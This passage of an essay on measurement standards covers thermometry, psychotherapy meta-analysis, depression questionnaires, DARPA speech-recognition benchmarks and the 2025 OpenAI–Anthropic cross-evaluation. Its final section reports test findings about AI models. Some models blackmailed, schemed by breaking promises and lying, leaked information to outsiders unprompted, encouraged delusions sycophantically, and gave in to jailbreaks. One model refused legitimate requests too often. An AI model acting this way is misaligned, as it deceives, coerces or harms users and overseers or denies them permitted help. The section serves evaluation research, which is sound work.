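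Isaac's best evidence comes from methods that rest on different assumptions. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of substance from the random motion of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan estimated it from the electric charge on drops of oil. Their results were similar, which would have been unlikely if both methods were wrong. This is a stronger test than Regnault's, since two air thermometers can share a fault. Such agreement doesn't prove that scientists have the right theory of what they are measuring, and Isaac claims only that the measured points and the distances between them are real.

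Agreement between methods can also be given too much weight. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated furnace temperatures from how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics used other methods that gave much lower temperatures. Chang found that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. This agreement was a reason to prefer them because they worked in different ways, but it would have been a weak reason if the critics had adjusted their methods to match.

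A more sceptical view is that the circularity never goes away. The 2022 conference abstract *measurement hermeneutics and standardization* argues that Chang and others play down how persistent it is, and that standards hold only for a time. The history partly supports this. Scientists now define the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, by fixing the value of a physical constant instead of relying on a particular substance, but they still need theory and real instruments to put the definition into practice. Every standard is therefore open to revision, though the latest thermometers are still better than Halley's.

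Iteration in thermometry also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Ice, air and water stayed the same while the instruments improved, so Chang could repeat De Luc's experiments more than two centuries later. Developers replace their models within months. If they correct a test after the old model is unavailable, they can't measure that model again.

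## Psychotherapy research with many different outcome measures

Psychotherapy researchers can tell how depressed a person is only from questionnaires, interviews and clinical judgement, and they have no fixed point to check these against, as thermometer makers had with melting ice. Patalay and Fried report in *Prescribing measures* that researchers used more than 280 scales for depression over a century, and that 30 trials of depression treatments used 19 different outcome measures. If nobody could combine findings made with different measures, we would expect psychotherapy researchers to have learned very little.

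For decades, psychotherapy researchers could not agree whether therapy worked at all. In 1952, the psychologist Hans Eysenck reviewed several studies and concluded that therapy was worthless and that patients who improved would have recovered anyway, according to *Contentious Exchange With Hans Eysenck Regarding Psychotherapy's Effectiveness* (2023) by his opponent Gene Glass. Later reviewers who disagreed with Eysenck counted the studies that found a statistically significant benefit, a method that ignores the size of the benefit and favours large studies.

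### A common unit

Smith and Glass (1977), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, tried to collect every controlled study instead. They fully analysed 375, each of which compared people in therapy with an untreated group or with people in a different therapy. The outcomes included anxiety, self-esteem, school grades and physical signs of stress. To combine them, Smith and Glass converted every result into an effect size:

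effect size = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / standard deviation of control group

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1 means that the average treated person did better than 84% of the control group. Glass had named this way of statistically combining studies "meta-analysis" the year before.

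The method doesn't require researchers to agree on a scale, because each study has its own control group and measures both groups the same way. A harsh questionnaire worsens both groups' scores, so subtracting one mean from the other removes the questionnaire's effect. The subtraction doesn't remove interactions between the treatment and the questionnaire, such as the advantage a therapy gains when the questionnaire covers exactly the symptoms it targets. Two system cards usually have no equivalent of the control group, so a reader can't make the same subtraction with them.

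Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose two trials use the same depression questionnaire, and therapy improves the average score by 5 points in both. One trial recruits people with mild to severe depression, and its control group's scores have a standard deviation of 10. The other recruits only people with moderate depression, so the scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 5.

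| | Gain | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed sample | 5 points | 10 points | 0.5 |
| Moderate cases only | 5 points | 5 points | 1.0 |

A reader who saw only the effect sizes would think therapy had worked twice as well in the second trial. Here the reader could compare the original points instead, but not when the trials use different questionnaires, as they do in the cases the method was designed for.

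### What the pooled studies showed

The 375 studies produced 833 effect sizes, because many measured several outcomes or measured them more than once. The average was 0.68, which puts the average client ahead of 75% of untreated people. Only 12% of the effects were negative, compared with the roughly half expected if therapy did nothing and the studies had no flaws. *What research says about the effectiveness of psychotherapy* (1982) describes a larger version of the analysis, with 475 studies and 1,766 effect sizes, which also found a benefit.

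Smith and Glass also compared types of therapy. Behavioural therapies, such as gradually exposing relaxed patients to what they fear, had an average effect of about 0.8. Other therapies, including those derived from Freud, averaged about 0.6. But researchers studying behavioural therapies measured outcomes about two months after treatment, compared with five months for the others, and relied slightly more on subjective measures.

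In the roughly 50 studies that tested both kinds of therapy against the same control group, the difference shrank from 0.2 to 0.07, with a standard error of 0.06, so it could easily have been due to chance. These studies resembled the crossed design described earlier for AI models. Most of the behavioural therapies' apparent lead disappeared when researchers assessed both kinds of therapy with the same measures under the same conditions.

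### Eysenck's objection

Eysenck's reply, *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978), accused Smith and Glass of abandoning critical judgement. He wrote that they had combined good studies with bad ones, and that the studies were "dissimilar with respect to nearly all the vital parameters". Of the study features Smith and Glass had examined, the subjectivity of the outcome measure correlated most strongly with effect size. Eysenck thought this alone invalidated their statistics, especially because therapists had sometimes assessed their own patients. He added in a later article that grouping different causes together could produce meaningless estimates.

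In their original paper, Smith and Glass had defended combining different outcomes. They argued that all the outcomes were related to well-being in some way, and that the researchers in each study had already decided what counted as improvement. They had also recorded the type of every outcome, so anyone could separate the types again. Glass (2023) summarized the critics' position as the view that studies can't be compared unless they are the same, and said the critics had no logic on their side.

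In that form, the objection does prove too much. The results of identical studies would differ only by chance, so there would be little reason to compare them. Glass and his co-authors also answered the complaint about mixing apples and oranges by pointing out that both are fruit. That answer helps someone who wants to know about fruit in general, but not someone choosing between apples and oranges.

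Despite the complaint about bad studies, poor design doesn't seem to have created the benefit. Miller, who writes a blog on psychotherapy, reports that Smith and Glass found average effects of 0.78 in studies rated low and medium for design, and 0.88 in those rated high. This comparison doesn't resolve the complaint about subjective measures, because a well-designed trial can still rely on patients' opinions.

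The outcomes that Smith and Glass called "adjustment", which often included time in hospital or prison, are better evidence on that point. A patient's wish to please the therapist affects these less, and they still showed an average effect of about 0.6. Subjective measures may well have inflated the overall figure of 0.68, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

Eysenck had a stronger case for requesting placebo groups. Comparing treated people with untreated people can't show whether the treated people improved because of the therapy's particular techniques or because someone paid attention to them and led them to expect improvement.

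### When an average over different outcomes is meaningful

Smith and Glass imagined a senator deciding on a research budget who wanted to know what effect therapy had "on anything". An average over different outcomes can answer that question if people agree which direction is better for each outcome and the mix of outcomes reflects what the senator cares about.

It becomes misleading when someone compares two averages that contain different mixes. Smith and Glass found effects of about 1.0 on fear and anxiety and about 0.6 on adjustment. Suppose that two therapies both have exactly these effects, but researchers study them with different measures:

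- **Therapy A**, with three-quarters of its results from fear measures: 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9
- **Therapy B**, with one-quarter from fear measures: 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7

The therapies are equally effective, but A appears better by 0.2. Researchers usually correct this by analysing each kind of outcome separately, so that the comparison on fear uses only results about fear.

Even within one kind of outcome, results may vary more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this heterogeneity, and many meta-analyses now allow for it explicitly:

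observed effect = average effect + real difference between studies + chance

The effects in Smith and Glass's collection had a standard deviation of 0.67, almost as large as the average effect. The studies had about 67 people per group on average, and with groups of that size, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.18. Even with just ten people in every group, chance would give about 0.46. Much of the variation therefore came from real differences between the studies, including their measures and biases. The study features that Smith and Glass recorded accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

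With so much variation, the average does little to help a particular patient choose a treatment. *Preventive Treatments for Psychosis* makes this point about a later dispute over pooling results for drugs, psychological therapies and dietary treatments. A pooled effect might show that treatment works overall, but a doctor would still not know which treatment to offer.

### Seven scales for depression

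Analysing outcomes separately helps only if the measures grouped together assess the same thing. In psychology, the jingle fallacy is the assumption that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name. Readers could easily make this mistake with the "agent safety" benchmarks described earlier.

The psychologist Eiko Fried examined seven common depression scales in *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2016). Between them, the scales covered 52 different symptoms. About 40% of these appeared in only one scale, and 12%, or about six symptoms, appeared in all seven. Fried measured the overlap between each pair of scales with the Jaccard index:

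overlap = symptoms in both scales / symptoms in either scale

The index is 0 if two scales share no symptoms and 1 if they cover exactly the same ones. The average was 0.36, and individual pairs ranged from 0.26 to 0.61. Two scales of equal length with an index of 0.36 share just over half of their symptoms.

Depression scales with little overlap in their questions could still rank patients in much the same order, because people with one symptom often have others. But Patalay and Fried cite evidence that the PHQ-9, a popular questionnaire, correlates only moderately with scales developed for clinics.

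The choice of scale can also affect who takes part in a study. The Hamilton scale concentrates on physical symptoms and the Beck scale on thoughts and feelings. Fried told Medical Xpress, in *The heterogeneous nature of depression* (2016), that a brain researcher who used one scale to recruit people would get a very different group from a researcher who used the other. Converting the two studies' results into effect sizes would not remove this difference between their participants.

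A shared definition of depression doesn't solve this problem either. The standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms. The British Psychological Society's *Depression* explains that a diagnosis requires at least one of two core symptoms and at least four of the other seven. Two patients who each have one core symptom and four others may have only one entry on the list in common. If that entry is the one for sleep, which covers both insomnia and sleeping too much, they may have no actual symptom in common.

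### The funders' requirement

In July 2020, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) and the Wellcome Trust, two of the largest funders of mental health research, announced a set of common measures. *Common metrics for mental health?* (Dalzell, 2020) reports the argument of Wellcome's Miranda Wolpert that without some common metrics, scientists could not tell whether they were "investigating the same or different things". Her argument is close to the strong claim that findings can't be compared without shared standards.

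The funders chose four questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | For whom | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Adults | Depression |
| GAD-7 | Adults | Anxiety |
| RCADS | Children and adolescents | Depression and anxiety |
| WHODAS | Adults | Effect on daily functioning |

In *Standardization of health outcomes assessment for depression and anxiety*, an international working group had already recommended the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 for tracking patients' outcomes, citing their excellent measurement properties and many translations. The group also warned that the GAD-7 might miss the effects of treatment on some anxiety disorders. For example, people too frightened to leave the house may feel little anxiety while they stay at home.

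Patalay and Fried published their objections within months. They agreed that standardisation had obvious benefits, but argued that the funders were requiring imperfect measures too early. The PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire designed to screen for depression, not to track its severity during treatment. Its nine symptoms are also almost the same as the DSM's, and many researchers had by then come to doubt the DSM's categories. The funders allowed additional scales, but there may be no time for them in a large survey.

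Their most important argument is that a result that holds on several different scales is stronger evidence than one repeated on a single scale. If two trials of a treatment use different scales and reach different conclusions, the scales may be the reason, and a common scale would remove that uncertainty. But if both trials use the same scale and find a benefit, the treatment might still help only with the symptoms on that scale, or make others worse, and neither trial would show it. Two air thermometers could share a fault in the same way.

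Patalay and Fried also expected the choice to be hard to reverse. Other funders, journals and health services might treat the four questionnaires as a gold standard, and long-running studies might switch to them and lose continuity with their earlier data. They cited the DSM as a precedent because it had proved difficult to change even with the best intentions. They wanted funders to approve a wider set of measures, test them in different settings before requiring them, and introduce the policy slowly enough to see its effects.

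### What has happened since 2020

The requirement is still in place, though it is fairly flexible. Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* tells researchers collecting new data on anxiety or depression to use at least one of the four questionnaires, whichever suits their question. It doesn't have to be their main outcome measure, they can add any others, and Wellcome may grant exceptions. In December 2024, NIMH issued a new notice on its expectations, which runs until January 2029. Canada's health research agency, CIHR, is running a pilot. Its *Common Measures in Mental Health Research* says that funded teams may opt out and that their choice doesn't affect how the agency rates applications.

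Supporters of common measures concede much of the criticism. Krause, Gosling and colleagues (2026), in *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health*, call the four questionnaires a "pragmatic starting point" and say no perfect measure exists. Wellcome is now paying for continually updated reviews of how well each questionnaire works in different populations. That project began in December 2025, according to CRESS's *METHODS develops a living evidence synthesis platform for the psychometric properties*. Patalay and Fried had wanted this kind of assessment done before the questionnaires were required, but it began five years after.

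It is less clear whether the choice has locked the field in. The funders still recommend the same four questionnaires, as Patalay and Fried feared, but this could also mean that nobody has found a better set. Researchers are still developing other measures, and in June 2026 the Digital Medicine Society's *DATAcc by DiMe releases first set of digital measures* announced a separate set of digital measures for common mental health disorders. The reviews will be a better test of lock-in, because if they find that one of the questionnaires works badly in some populations, the funders will have to decide whether to replace it.

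### Which findings accumulated

Researchers now have a much better answer to whether therapy helps on average. Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, collected 415 randomised trials with 71,454 participants. To see how much the result depended on analysts' choices, they ran 4,281 meta-analyses, varying such things as the patients, the type of therapy, the comparison group and the statistical method. The average effect was 0.56, on a measure very similar to Smith and Glass's, and 90% of the analyses found an effect above 0.24, a proposed minimum for a benefit that matters to patients.

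The 4,281 analyses reused the same trials, so they are not independent confirmations. Only 35% of the trials had a low risk of bias. Estimates were higher when the comparison group was on a waiting list, when analysts included the weaker studies, and when they didn't correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eysenck was right that study quality and comparison groups affect the size of the benefit, but wrong to think that better experiments might leave no good evidence of a benefit.

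This result counts against the strong claim, because researchers combined findings from many scales that nobody had agreed on in advance. But they did need some agreement on reporting. Smith and Glass could not recover an effect size from a study that gave only its level of statistical significance, and Krause and colleagues say that fewer than half of depression studies report outcomes that can be combined. Requiring every study to publish its means and standard deviations would help, even if researchers kept their own scales.

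Researchers have made less progress in determining which therapy works best. *Raising Awareness for the Replication Crisis in Clinical Psychology* describes three meta-analyses that compared psychodynamic therapy, which grew out of Freud's, with other treatments. One found long-term psychodynamic therapy clearly superior to shorter treatments, another found no evidence that it was, and the third favoured cognitive behavioural therapy over short-term psychodynamic therapy. The conflict is partly about definitions, since they did not all compare the same treatments. But the article also attributes it to researchers' loyalty to particular therapies and their freedom to choose which studies to include.

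Researchers also disagree about what depression is and why treatments for it work. More trials of the same kind won't settle either question, because a total score can improve by the same amount when patients sleep better or when they feel less guilty. Wellcome's rule may help, since it requires researchers to report the answer to every item as well as the total. If psychologists later decide that depression is several conditions, they can regroup those answers, but they will have no data on symptoms that the questionnaires didn't cover.

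## Speech recognition after a shared test was imposed

Psychotherapy researchers pooled their findings for decades before funders chose common measures. In speech recognition, by contrast, the main American funder imposed a common test in the mid-1980s, and steady progress followed. This is the strongest historical case for setting standards before comparing findings.

### Pierce's letter

In 1969, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. Slides from IEEE (2021) reproduce part of its summary: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

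In a Japanese article also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Furui (2015) outlines Pierce's argument. Pierce thought that people hear only a small part of what others say and guess the rest. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners can't. Pierce concluded that a general-purpose recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that the research had produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge, and was "experience" rather than "experiment".

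Pierce put the best results at about 95% accuracy, with small vocabularies and few speakers. Nobody could compare such figures, because the systems had not been tested on the same recordings. Recognising 95% of spoken digits from one familiar voice is much easier than recognising 95% of 100 different words from strangers.

According to Furui, the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years, until a researcher seconded from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Pierce's earlier assessment of American spending on machine translation, in the 1960s, had an even larger effect. The statistician David Donoho writes in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) that Pierce cut that research to almost nothing for decades.

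### The common task method

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, responded to these problems with a new way of organising research. The linguist Mark Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, dates it to about 1986 and calls it the "common task" method. Its sponsors supplied five things:

- training recordings with correct transcripts, which every team could use
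- a separate set of test recordings, which the teams could not see in advance
- an agreed measure of error
- a neutral body to do the scoring, usually the US standards agency NIST
- workshops where the teams presented their results and explained their methods

Teams could not adjust their systems to the test recordings, which were hidden from them. A neutral scorer kept teams from gaining an advantage by writing their own tests. SWE-bench Verified has common tasks and a scoring rule, but developers can see the tasks and run the benchmark themselves.

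Producing the recordings was a large job. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because a shortage of data that researchers could share was holding the field back.

### Word error rate

The agreed measure was the word error rate. Scoring software lines up the machine's transcript with a human one and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

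word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with others, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added, and N is the number of words in the human transcript.

Suppose someone says "do not take the blue pill at night" and the machine writes "do take the blue bill at the night". It left out "not", replaced "pill" with "bill" and added "the". That is three errors in eight spoken words, so the error rate is 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the machine adds enough words.

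Leaving out "not" reverses the instruction, but the measure counts it the same as the extra "the". This is crude, but anyone who has both transcripts can check the result. Researchers still use NIST's scoring software, for example Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* ("ASR" stands for automatic speech recognition).

### Falling error rates

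The organisers kept choosing speech that was harder to recognise. A NIST chart reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* begins with a 1988 test in which people read sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tests used newspaper text with up to 20,000 different words, telephone conversations and news broadcasts. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* added meetings in 2002, and its autumn 2004 round covered Mandarin and Arabic as well as English.

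Error rates fell quickly on broadcast speech. In a 1995 pilot using a business radio programme, the best system had an error rate of 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest rate on broadcast news was 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998, a 17% reduction in one year. At that pace, the error rate would halve in just under four years.

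Comparisons within a year are more reliable than comparisons between years, because all the systems in one evaluation were tested on the same recordings. NIST needed new recordings once teams had seen the old ones, so part of a fall in error rates between years could come from easier recordings. The 1995 figure is the hardest to compare because that test used only one programme.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found error rates often close to zero for mainstream American English. Pierce had doubted that a machine could be this accurate without a native speaker's intelligence.

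### How much the shared test contributed

Donoho calls the common task method part of the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He says it let many teams compete on one clearly defined goal and let sponsors pick winners without arguing about theories. He also cites Liberman's observation that error rates in such competitions usually fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most progress comes from small improvements, and a gain of one percentage point can be cause for celebration.

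A shared test is especially useful for recognising small improvements, because a one-point difference between results on different recordings could easily come from the recordings themselves. The workshops let other teams copy these improvements.

Donoho goes further, saying that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. This is weaker evidence for the method than it sounds, because sponsors can run such competitions only where software can score the answers. Those fields might have advanced faster than others anyway, since a researcher working alone can also measure progress in them.

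Data and computing power also mattered. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) attributes the recent gains to deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and to large training datasets. OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours of recordings, while LibriSpeech, a popular public dataset, has about 1,000. The 1998 test gives a rough idea of how much extra computing helped at the time. Among systems that transcribed a recording in less than ten times its length, the best had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 13.5% for the best system without that limit. That difference is almost as large as the improvement from 1997 to 1998, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

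But the effects of the shared test are hard to separate from those of the shared data, because DARPA's method supplied both. Liberman observed that the data played a crucial role and that researchers reused it in unexpected ways. Competitions also helped researchers decide which methods to give more data and computing, and Donoho says deep learning became popular because it won several of them.

The European Commission rejected a programme like the American one after analysing the cost, according to *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)*, a 1996 paper on language software. Europe still can't show how speech recognition would have developed without the shared test, because researchers outside the United States could read the American results and NIST opened its later evaluations to anyone.

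The shared test is probably a better explanation for why improvements from different laboratories built on each other than for the size of the total gain. This is still good evidence for the weak claim that findings don't build on each other without shared standards.

### Methods that the score did not reward

Critics thought the competitions made researchers too cautious about new ideas. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, a European report from 1996, describes criticism of similar American evaluations of systems that process written text. Critics said these evaluations did too little for promising technologies and to some degree encouraged shortcuts that suited the task. A team also had to build a complete system before it could enter, so a researcher with one good component had no easy way to test it.

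The GATE paper adds that tying funding to scores encouraged researchers to use whatever worked, even when theory suggested a different approach. But it notes that speech recognition had achieved its recent successes in the same kind of culture.

Some people in the field doubted that small improvements would be enough. In 1995, two papers at a scientific meeting argued that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people and that steady progress would close the gap. *Speech recognition technology* (Levinson, 1995) argued in response that machines were much further behind and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. Error rates kept falling, as the two papers predicted, but some of the later gains came from deep learning, which Levinson could reasonably count as the revolution he wanted.

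The competitions may have led researchers to neglect useful ideas, but the loss is hard to estimate because nobody can count methods that researchers never developed. A sponsor could reduce this risk by setting aside some money for work that doesn't have to improve the score within a year or two.

### Speakers hidden by the average

The better-documented drawback is that a system can score well on average and still work badly for some groups of people. Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. They matched 2,141 short recordings from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the recording's length. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Even Microsoft's system, the best of the five, had rates of 0.27 and 0.15.

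The difference is larger still for unusable transcripts. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 counts as unusable, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

Word choice and grammar don't seem to explain the gap. When Koenecke and colleagues compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, the error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. They think the likely cause is too little training audio from Black speakers. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may have contributed. But recordings with more features of African American English also had higher error rates, which suggests that region was not the main cause.

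An average can even improve while a system gets worse for a minority. Suppose white speakers provide 90% of the words in a test and Black speakers provide 10%, and an old system has the average error rates that Koenecke and colleagues found. A new system then does slightly better for white speakers and much worse for Black speakers:

| | White speakers | Black speakers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
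| Old system | 19% | 35% | 20.6% |
| New system (invented) | 17% | 45% | 19.8% |

A team competing on the overall score would choose the new system.

Later studies also found gaps, though their sizes are not comparable because the speech was so different.

| Study | Speech | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews, five systems | 19% | 35% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Patients talking to nurses at home, one Amazon system | 33% | 50% |
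| Scott and colleagues | Word lists, four systems tested in 2022 | 15% | 20% |

The medians in the second row come from *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024), as reported in the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. The five-point gap that Scott and colleagues found doesn't show that systems had improved since 2020, because a word list read aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview. Their study also had only four speakers in each group, and IBM's system had the same error rate for both groups.

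Metzger and colleagues looked for a trend directly by running their 16 systems on the same eight datasets. They mostly studied people who speak English as a second language, so their results don't update the figures for Black Americans. In each dataset, they measured the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. With only 16 systems, they could have missed a modest improvement in the others. But some new systems were clearly worse than older ones for a particular accent, by up to 65 percentage points.

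Developers could miss these gaps partly because of the tests they chose. The reports on these systems described 61 evaluations on English speech, only 12 of which took any account of a range of accents. These researchers all found the gaps using word error rate, so the metric itself was not the obstacle. The usual tests contained too few of the affected speakers or reported only an average across everyone.

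### Agreement on a correct transcript

DARPA could impose a test early because people already largely agreed on what a correct transcript was. Two people who listen to a clear recording will write down nearly the same words, even if they have opposite theories of speech. In terms of the five layers, researchers agreed on the phenomenon before DARPA standardised the tasks, the protocol and the scale.

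DARPA's researchers could have chosen speech understanding, a goal on which people agreed less, instead of transcription. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, defines understanding as turning speech into appropriate actions, such as answering a question correctly, and calls most uses of transcription artificial. But transcription is easier to score, because a scorer doesn't have to decide which action would be appropriate.

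Even transcripts can't be scored without some conventions. Before calculating error rates, Koenecke and colleagues removed words such as "um" and changed "gonna" to "going to" and "aks" to "ask". They made the last change because none of the systems would spell the word as some Black speakers pronounce it. Anyone can apply such rules without settling a deeper dispute, but deciding whose speech belongs in the test is harder. Metzger and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks amount to an unstated policy in favour of mainstream American English.

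Some tests of AI models resemble transcription in that developers can usually agree on the result, such as whether a model broke into a browser. A shared hidden test of such abilities could work much as DARPA's did.

Sycophancy is different because developers may disagree about what counts as sycophantic. If a user proposes a mediocre business plan and the model praises its strengths before mentioning a weakness, one developer may call the answer sycophantic and another may call it polite. A neutral scorer would have to adopt one developer's definition or invent a third. The resulting scores would be comparable, but only as measures of sycophancy under that definition. Psychologists objected for the same reason when funders required particular depression questionnaires.

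Competition would make a poor definition more harmful. A team that lowers its word error rate has usually built a better transcriber, because users want correct words. But a developer could lower its score on a disputed sycophancy test just by training its model to avoid phrases that the scorer penalizes.

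## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models on sycophancy, misuse and other disputed behaviours without first agreeing how to define or measure any of them. Each company took tests it had developed for its own models and ran them on the other's as well. They published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

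Both reports cover the same six models, so together they come close to a crossed design. The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models do this only when a setting is turned on. Newer models have since replaced all six, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, so the exercise is now more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current models.

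### What the companies agreed on

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on very few rules for the tests. Each gave the other access to its models through its API, the interface that outside programmers use, and relaxed some external safety filters. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which may add instructions and filters. The companies also exchanged results before publication to catch serious misunderstandings.

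The two companies did not agree on tasks, scoring or settings. OpenAI ran most of its tests with Claude's reasoning on, while Anthropic left it off in its main tests. This difference matters because OpenAI found that reasoning sometimes made Claude behave worse.

The companies could not run every test on every model. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. It also left out tests that require reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI left out tests that use developer messages, a separate layer of instructions that its own models accept but Claude does not.

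### Anthropic's auditing agent

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests. The auditor started from one of 250 seed prompts, each a short description of a situation to explore, and played the user in a long conversation with the model under test. It could also write the model's standing instructions, give it imaginary tools and invent their results.

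A second copy of Opus 4 scored each finished conversation for misuse, sycophancy and other behaviours. It didn't see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where the model named itself. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Researchers also read through results.

When their standing instructions encouraged misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning attacks or making drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 helped with many of the same tasks, but it often gave less help and took more persuading. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

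o3 also refused more requests that it should have accepted. The judge gave it a high score for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Bowman and colleagues considered sycophancy a problem to some degree in every model except o3, though o3 also sometimes went along with a user's implausible suspicions. The most worrying form was encouraging apparently delusional beliefs, which was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models usually pushed back at first and began encouraging the beliefs after a few turns, so a single-answer test would have missed it.

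All six models occasionally leaked evidence of apparent large-scale wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. Anthropic published no scores for deception or self-preservation because the auditor often failed to set up those complicated scenarios properly and the judge often failed to track the consequences of the model's actions.

Anthropic also used a few hand-built scenarios that give a model a reason to do something harmful, such as blackmail. In these, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates aren't comparable with the other models'.

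### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tested four areas. The first was the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should follow its developer's instructions over a user's when they conflict. In one test, users tried to trick the model into revealing a secret password contained in its instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In longer conversations where users pressed the model to break its instructions, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

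The second area was jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden answers by disguising the request. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as putting it in another language or a code. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. Claude was most vulnerable to questions about how people had done something harmful in the past.

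The third was hallucination, or stating false things as facts. OpenAI asked factual questions and didn't let the models look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They made far fewer false statements than OpenAI's reasoning models, but also gave fewer correct answers. On one of the two question sets, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

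An invented example shows why the hallucination results don't produce a simple ranking. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| Bold model | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Both models are right 40% of the time when they answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, the cautious model scores 12 − 18*k* and the bold one 40 − 60*k*. They tie when *k* is two-thirds. A larger penalty puts the cautious model ahead, and a smaller one puts the bold model ahead. Running the same questions on both models can't determine what *k* should be.

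The last area was scheming, which in OpenAI's tests meant taking a forbidden or harmful action and then possibly lying about it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, designed 13 scenarios. In one, the model has to promise not to use a powerful tool and then finds that using it would produce a much better outcome. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 with reasoning on and o4-mini schemed relatively often. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the average scheming rate was below 25% for every model.

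### Why a difference can mean more than a score

Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute values of the auditor's scores "are not meaningful", because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary choice of seed prompts. But they say clear differences between models generally reflect noticeable differences in behaviour.

In the earlier decomposition of a score, the seed prompts and the judge's strictness are mostly part of the test effect. All six models were tested with the same seeds and judge, so subtracting one model's score from another's removes the test effect, but not interaction or noise.

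The size of a difference is still hard to interpret. Suppose model X averages 6 points out of 10 for misuse on seeds that invite misuse, model Y averages 3, and both score 0 on every other seed. If 100 of the 250 seeds invite misuse, their overall scores are 2.4 and 1.2. If only 25 do, the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. X is worse both times, but the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3 without any change in either model.

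If, for example, X were more willing to help with drugs and Y with hacking, the ranking would also depend on how many seeds concerned each subject. Anthropic's claim is therefore most reliable for large differences that appear across many kinds of seed.

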